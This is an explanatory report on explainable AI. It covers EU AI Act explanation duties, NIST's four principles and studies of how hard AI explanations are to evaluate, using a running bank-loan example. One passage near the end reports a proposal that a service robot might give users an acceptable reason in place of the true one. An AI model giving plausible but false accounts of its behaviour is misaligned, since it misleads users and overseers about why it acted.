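The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to be correct and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could reduce its accuracy. When appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups. A loan officer might learn, for example, that the system often misjudges people with short job histories. "Interpret" in the article is close to Broniatowski's sense of knowing what an output means for the decision at hand. Details of how the system can help explain its output are required only "where applicable", so the article does not seem to rule out black boxes.

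Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies to all the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's phrase "main elements", like "principal reasons" in US law, suggests a partial explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This matches the Court's reasoning about the GDPR, but Article 86 doesn't set that test.

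Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a refused borrower might have to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive. It could matter more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read an AI system's score, since a person made the final decision.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement did not affect Article 86, which is in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not change that date.

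On paper, people have had this right for four months, but a bank has two possible arguments against it. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed, so the bank could claim that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027. It could also cite Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk chapter applies, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this article could exempt every loan model that banks use today. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

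The exemption's stated purpose in the amending regulation is to let companies keep selling an unchanged system without new requirements or certification. This supports reading the exemption as a rule about product design, which would not affect Article 86. But the wording of Article 111(2) is not limited to product design, and a court may have to settle the question.

Because of the postponement, deployers may also owe people explanations more than a year before suppliers must give deployers the information in Article 13. Jankov and Piernot warn in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. Its logs may record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or threshold the service used. Until Article 13 applies, a bank would have to require this information in its contract with the supplier.

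### NIST's four principles

The four principles in NIST's 2021 report are not law, but they distinguish more clearly than these laws between what an explanation owes its recipient and what it owes the facts. Phillips and colleagues define them as follows:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
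- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unreadable reason can satisfy it. The knowledge limits principle covers cases the system should not decide. For example, if hardly any of the bank's past loans went to people under 25, the model should perhaps refer a 22-year-old's application to a loan officer.

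Whether an explanation is "meaningful" depends on the recipient, so the same table of weights can be meaningful to the bank's statistician but not to the applicant. An auditor would test "explanation accuracy" by comparing the explanation with the model. An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. The asthma graph from the pneumonia model accurately described the model, even though acting on the prediction could have killed people.

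CK's case shows that an explanation can satisfy one principle but not the other. Anyone could understand a report that she had very good credit standing, but it apparently didn't reflect the assessment that led to the refusal. The expert's formula would have been accurate, but the Court thought a complex formula alone was not intelligible enough. A bank can often satisfy both principles by telling the applicant one true and relevant fact and giving the full calculation to an auditor.

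The laws give these two principles different weight. US credit law puts accuracy first, since a lender that based its decision on the age of a car has to disclose that reason even if the applicant will find it baffling. The Court of Justice requires both, so an explanation has to be intelligible and describe the procedure the company "actually applied". Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but doesn't mention accuracy. A bank would struggle to defend a false reason as one of the "main elements" of its decision, but an applicant would have little cause to question a false reason that was clear and plausible.

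## Why explanations are hard to assess

A bank that must give its customers "clear and meaningful" explanations has to find out whether its letters meet that standard. It could show a letter to a few hundred people, ask them questions about the loan model and count the right answers. But the count would be hard to interpret, because it depends both on how much of the model's reasoning the letter reveals and on who reads it.

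### One score with several possible causes

Suppose the bank has a full and a partial explanation of its model, and tests each by asking people to predict the model's decision on a new applicant. The full explanation lets 90% of experts and 55% of lay people predict correctly, while the partial one lets 70% of each group do so. If *e* is the share of experts among the recipients, the full explanation's overall score is

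0.90*e* + 0.55(1 − *e*) = 0.55 + 0.35*e*.

The partial explanation always scores 0.70, so the full one wins only if *e* is more than 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%.

| Share of experts | Full explanation | Partial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 70% |
| 43% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 76% | 70% |

The full explanation is 20 points better than the partial one for experts and 15 points worse for everyone else. A laboratory that tested mostly data scientists would therefore recommend the full explanation, and one that tested members of the public would recommend the partial one, without either making a mistake. If 43% of the participants are experts, the total scores are equal, and somebody who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

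The bank could avoid this problem by reporting the two groups separately, but it would have to know in advance that expertise was the difference that mattered, rather than, for example, patience or fluency in the letter's language.

A poor result also doesn't show what went wrong, and each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If guessing would be right half the time, the lay people's 55% is barely better than chance. The system may behave too erratically for any readable explanation to help people predict it. The explanation may leave out something important, as the Shapley values did for the car loan. The recipients may lack background knowledge, such as how long a missed payment counts against them. Or the task may be unsuitable because the questions concern applicants whom the explanation doesn't cover.

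### DARPA's measures and results

Gunning and Aha write that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but that researchers have to assess explanations by how much they help people. DARPA's evaluation framework listed five kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it records | A possible test at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is | The applicant rates her letter. |
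| Mental model | Whether the user understands single decisions and the whole system, knows its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do | She predicts whether the bank would lend to a neighbour. |
| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions | A loan officer overrules more of the model's mistakes. |
| Trust | Whether the user relies on the system when it is appropriate to | The officer accepts routine results but checks those for people with short job histories. |
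| Correctability | Whether the user can find and correct errors | A developer discovers that some records contain wrong incomes. |

DARPA marked correctability as "extra credit". Its teams were to compare four conditions:

- *Control*: people use a state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself.
- *Without explanation*: people use the team's new system with its explanations switched off.
- *Partial explanation*: the new system leaves out some components of its explanations.
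- *With explanation*: the new system explains everything it recommends or does.

This design can separate some of the causes of a poor score. If people do worse with the unexplained new system than with the control system, the new model is probably the cause. If removing one component of the explanation changes nothing, that component wasn't helping. But the four conditions don't vary the recipient or the task. Each team also chose its own test problem in the first phase, so a team with better scores might have chosen an easier problem.

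Turek presented mixed results in 2021. Of the roughly 12,700 participants, about 10,800 worked unsupervised and 1,900 were guided by a researcher. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only the decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help, and the mental effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The measures could also change over time, so a single session may not predict how someone will use a system over a year.

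Turek's slides give no effect sizes. They cite a May 2019 report on the programme's first phase, so these lessons may not draw on all 12,700 people. Still, the lessons suggest that people would sometimes have rated explanations well in a satisfaction survey when a performance test would have found no benefit. Similarly, the radiologists who were better at predicting an algorithm's answers than a collapsed lung would have done better on a test of their mental model than on a test of task performance.

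### A search for the cause of poor results

DARPA also funded a series of studies at Oregon State University in which researchers suspected one cause after another. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe the series in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. In the first study, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game in which it chose which of four areas to attack. One group got no explanation. The others saw saliency maps of what the AI was attending to, bars showing the rewards it expected, or both. Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end described how the AI worked.

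No type of explanation was clearly best. Only the people who saw both maps and bars described the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars helped more than the maps with predictions, but the results varied greatly from one decision to the next. No group showed signs of improving with practice.

The researchers first suspected that their AI, which had no model of the game with which to plan ahead, had nothing coherent for people to learn. They built another AI, for a more complicated game, that chose its moves by searching a tree of possible futures. The complete tree fully explained each decision but was far too big for anyone to use, so the researchers displayed only part of it. In a study with 22 people, the half who could explore the tree made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the other half.

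The researchers then noticed that participants had to invent their own way of using the explanations, and adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which people state what should happen, then what did happen and why. In a further experiment, experienced players without any AI training looked for ten flaws in the AI's reasoning. Those who followed the review procedure submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

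Both groups had the same AI and the same explanations. If the researchers had tested only the group without the procedure, they might have concluded that the explanations were poor, when the participants had trouble using them.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional ways of measuring how well people predict an AI can also mislead researchers about whom an explanation helps. For example, a count of correct predictions treats someone who chose the AI's close second choice the same as someone who chose a move it would never make. In a study with 69 people, Hamid and colleagues used a newer measure called "Loss in Value" to find out which participants the explanations were helping, and when.

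### Understanding a model without noticing its mistakes

In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether a good mental model helps people spot errors (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The two models made the same rounded predictions for ordinary flats, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

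Both models were weighted sums, so showing people the weights gave them a full explanation, and with only two features it was easy to follow. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. On DARPA's list, this counts as a better mental model.

Their decisions were no better, and they followed the model no more closely, than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's predictions. The model overvalued a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and more typical US prices had the same result.

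Two further experiments point to the cause. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the other, some of the 800 participants received a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to people who received the warning, but those who didn't receive it again did worse when they saw the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the flat. A loan officer who carefully checks the arithmetic in a points table might similarly overlook an implausible stated income.

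This seems to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations are especially valuable in unusual cases. But DARPA's teams tested many kinds of explanation, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only visible weights, in one kind of model, with lay participants. An estate agent would probably notice that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom flat, even with the weights on the screen.

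### Preferences, confidence and the feeling of understanding

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that even people's preferences depended on the task. Their simulated AI judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in a meal, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its answer either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

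In one experiment, 183 people did a *proxy task*, a simplified substitute for the real one. They knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In a separate experiment, 102 people did the real task of judging the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's advice with explanations, 19 had its advice alone and 18 had no help.

| | Proxy task: similar meals | Proxy task: ingredients | Real task: similar meals | Real task: ingredients |
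|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People preferred explanations that showed similar meals in the proxy task and explanations that listed ingredients in the real one. But in the real task, seeing similar meals helped them avoid more of the AI's mistakes. A designer who asked users of the real system which explanation they liked would therefore have chosen the one that left users more likely to accept bad advice.

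Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer in the proxy task, whereas in the real task they can glance at the ingredients and assume the AI is right. A third study supports this account. When 11 people did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Speaking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely. The sample, mostly graduate students, is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that asking people to think aloud, a standard research method, may change the behavior being studied.

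The explanations improved performance in the real task. People without help were right 46% of the time, those given only the AI's advice 68%, and those given both advice and explanations 74%. However, the AI alone would have been right about 75% of the time. Whether the explanations succeeded depends on whether the goal was to help people or to outperform the AI.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues of designs that make users think before they rely on an AI, for instance by having them decide in two steps. These designs reduced overreliance, the tendency to accept bad advice, more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

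Trust and confidence can be just as misleading. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a test in which people matched academic papers to suitable reviewers. Those who saw passages highlighted by popular explanation methods felt more confident but made worse decisions, even though most of them found the highlights helpful.

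People are also poor judges of whether an explanation is complete. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that an explanation feels complete if a person can picture it as one connected story. In two experiments, people rated a chain of causes as more complete than an explanation in which one cause has two effects or two causes have one effect, as the theory predicted. Suppose a bank tells one applicant that a missed payment lowered her score and that the low score led to her refusal. It tells another that a missed payment and a low income both led to his. On this theory, the first explanation should feel more complete, although the second gives more of the bank's reasons.

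An explanation can also feel complete without being true. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out that end users may not be able to tell a post hoc explanation from an account of the process that produced the decision. A satisfaction survey therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness, such as the randomisation test for saliency maps.

The measures don't always conflict. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* summarizes three studies of AI-assisted mushroom hunting. Visual explanations led to better-placed trust in the AI, and people made more correct decisions as a result. It may have helped that people who imagined eating the mushrooms had a strong reason to examine the explanations.

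*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. On average, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received the advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies at higher risk of bias, because of weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported them, tended to find larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

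Haag also compared counterfactuals, examples and scores showing each feature's contribution, and found no significant effect of explanation type. The type may hardly matter, or each type may help some recipients and hinder others, as in the bank's test with 43% experts. An average across studies can't distinguish between these unless enough of the studies report results for each group of recipients.

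### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers who can't afford to test real users on real tasks have to use substitutes. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divide evaluations into three levels according to how much they replace. (They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which combines the account and its reception.)

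An *application-grounded* evaluation uses real users and their real task, or a shortened version of it. For example, to test whether an explanation helps doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors diagnose it with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanation with ones written by people. This level gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive and the experiments are difficult to design.

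A *human-grounded* evaluation uses people, often lay people, on a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to differ. This is cheaper and suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Buçinca's proxy task was close to this level, and its results didn't carry over to the real task.

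A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no human subjects. Researchers choose a measurable proxy for readability, such as the number of leaves on a decision tree, and try to optimize it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that the proxy helps people. It may also suit immature methods, or cases where a human experiment would be unethical.

The cheaper levels of evaluation depend on evidence from the more expensive ones, but researchers rarely collect that evidence. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested the explanation method with people.

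The true share is probably higher. A paper could report a user study in its main text without using any of the search terms in its abstract, and some of the 18,254 papers may not have proposed an explanation method. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but smaller surveys that they cite found higher shares. One in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested with users, as did eight of 25 papers on explaining a particular kind of AI. One in five seems a better estimate for prominent research, though most papers would still offer no evidence from users.

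Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or on students when the intended users were pilots or doctors. Some only asked whether an explanation was explainable, "yes or no", or compared it with an alternative full of grammatical mistakes. Suh and colleagues note that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to create, so a method built with experts still needs to be tested.

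### Language models as stand-in recipients

Developers in other fields also avoid testing with the people they design for. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that a disability researcher told Suh's team that developers often "simulate" disabled users instead of recruiting them. In explainable AI, researchers can use a program in place of the person who would receive the explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposed simulations designed around one particular use of an explanation. Researchers now often use a language model, which can read an explanation in ordinary words and answer questions about it.

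A language model standing in for human readers can read thousands of explanations in an afternoon. Mayne and colleagues used such stand-ins to test models' written explanations on thousands of cases, which few research groups could pay enough people to do. Stand-ins are also useful for finding explanations that contain no helpful information. If a capable model can't predict a system any better after reading an explanation, a busy loan officer probably can't either, unless the officer knows something about lending that the model doesn't.

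Success is harder to interpret than failure. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested helped language models, but the gains for people might be larger or smaller. In the experiments with flats and meals, people's limited attention and reluctance to make an effort seem to have determined the results. A language model told to use an explanation will normally use it, so it is always doing something like the proxy task. It may also know things that the intended recipient doesn't, such as what statutory tax codes mean or that hospitals treat asthma patients with pneumonia more intensively.

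In the invented bank example, a language model that reads like an expert would score 90% with the full explanation and 70% with the partial one. The bank would then choose the full explanation and send it to lay applicants, only 55% of whom could use it.

Researchers can tell a language model to answer as a first-time borrower would, but they would still have to check its answers against those of real first-time borrowers. The most direct check is to give people and models the same explanations and see whether the same ones help both. If the results agree for one type of recipient and task, researchers would have good reason to use the model for similar tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise want researchers to validate a measurable property before relying on it.

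The scores can also depend on how researchers set up the test. In *automated interpretability*, a language model describes what a unit inside a neural network responds to, and another program scores the description, often by using it to predict when the unit will be active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in this process account for most of the variation in the scores. A high score may therefore reflect the set-up more than the quality of the description. This finding concerns descriptions of these units, and tests of letters to customers might give steadier results. A bank would still be wise to repeat its test with a different model and different instructions before trusting the outcome.

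### Fixing the recipient, the task and the goal

Explanations can still be assessed despite these difficulties, most of which arise when researchers ask whether an explanation is good in general. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation succeeds if it satisfies what a particular group wants in a particular context. In this account, a method produces information, the information helps somebody understand the system, and that understanding helps them get what they want. The context affects the last two steps, since a clear written explanation may be useless to someone with no time to read it.

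When an explanation fails, researchers can look for the fault at several points in the chain. Suppose the bank wants its letters to help first-time borrowers it has refused choose a change that would get them a loan. It recruits 200 of them and gives half the current letter and the other half a new one. Each person picks one change, and the bank runs the altered application through its model. For the applicant with 4 points on the points table, choosing to clear the missed payment would count as a success, but choosing a pay rise of 5,000 would not.

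If the new letter does no better, the bank can check each step. A developer can check whether the letter describes the model accurately, and a short quiz can show whether people understood it. If they understood it but still chose badly, they may need help applying it. If they chose well but didn't act, the obstacle may be their circumstances rather than the letter. The bank can learn much more from these checks than from a single score, and it doesn't need a general definition of a good explanation to run them.

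The goal chosen for an explanation can lower the standard it is held to. When a service robot has surprised its user, Sheh and Monteath think it may be better for the robot to give a reason the user will accept than the true one, provided that reason fits the robot's behaviour well enough. For an accident investigation or a legal audit, they insist on an account drawn from the process that made the decision. A bank that chose "fewer complaints" as its goal could pass its own test with reassuring but false letters. It should therefore also test whether the letters are true.

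The main drawback is that the results are narrow. The bank's result would apply only to first-time borrowers, that model and those letters. A bank with three kinds of recipient, four tasks and five explanations would need 60 separate results, and some would go out of date whenever it retrained the model. Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications that call for explanations in order to make systems fairer, safer or more useful, among other aims. Most only claimed that explanations would help, so they offer few results that a bank could use.

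Doshi-Velez and Kim hope to generalize across tasks by building a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each cell a measure of how well the method worked on that task. Software could then look for patterns and predict the empty cells, as a film service predicts ratings. They suggest that tasks may be similar if their users have about the same expertise and the same amount of time, or if their users need to understand one decision rather than the whole system. A nurse at a bedside and a moderator judging an abusive post might therefore need similar explanations. But filling even part of the table would be expensive, and they present these similarities as hypotheses for others to test.

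The experiments with flats suggest that the table would need more detail. The effect of seeing the weights changed when participants made their own estimates first, even though the people, task, model and weights stayed the same. The order of events on the screen could therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

The benefit of having people commit to an answer first may be one of the more general findings. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made the best decisions when they had to reach a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's. The Oregon State procedure also asked people to commit to a prediction first, though the researchers didn't test that step separately. The three studies used different tasks and different kinds of AI, so a bank could reasonably try the same approach with its loan officers before paying for a better explanation.
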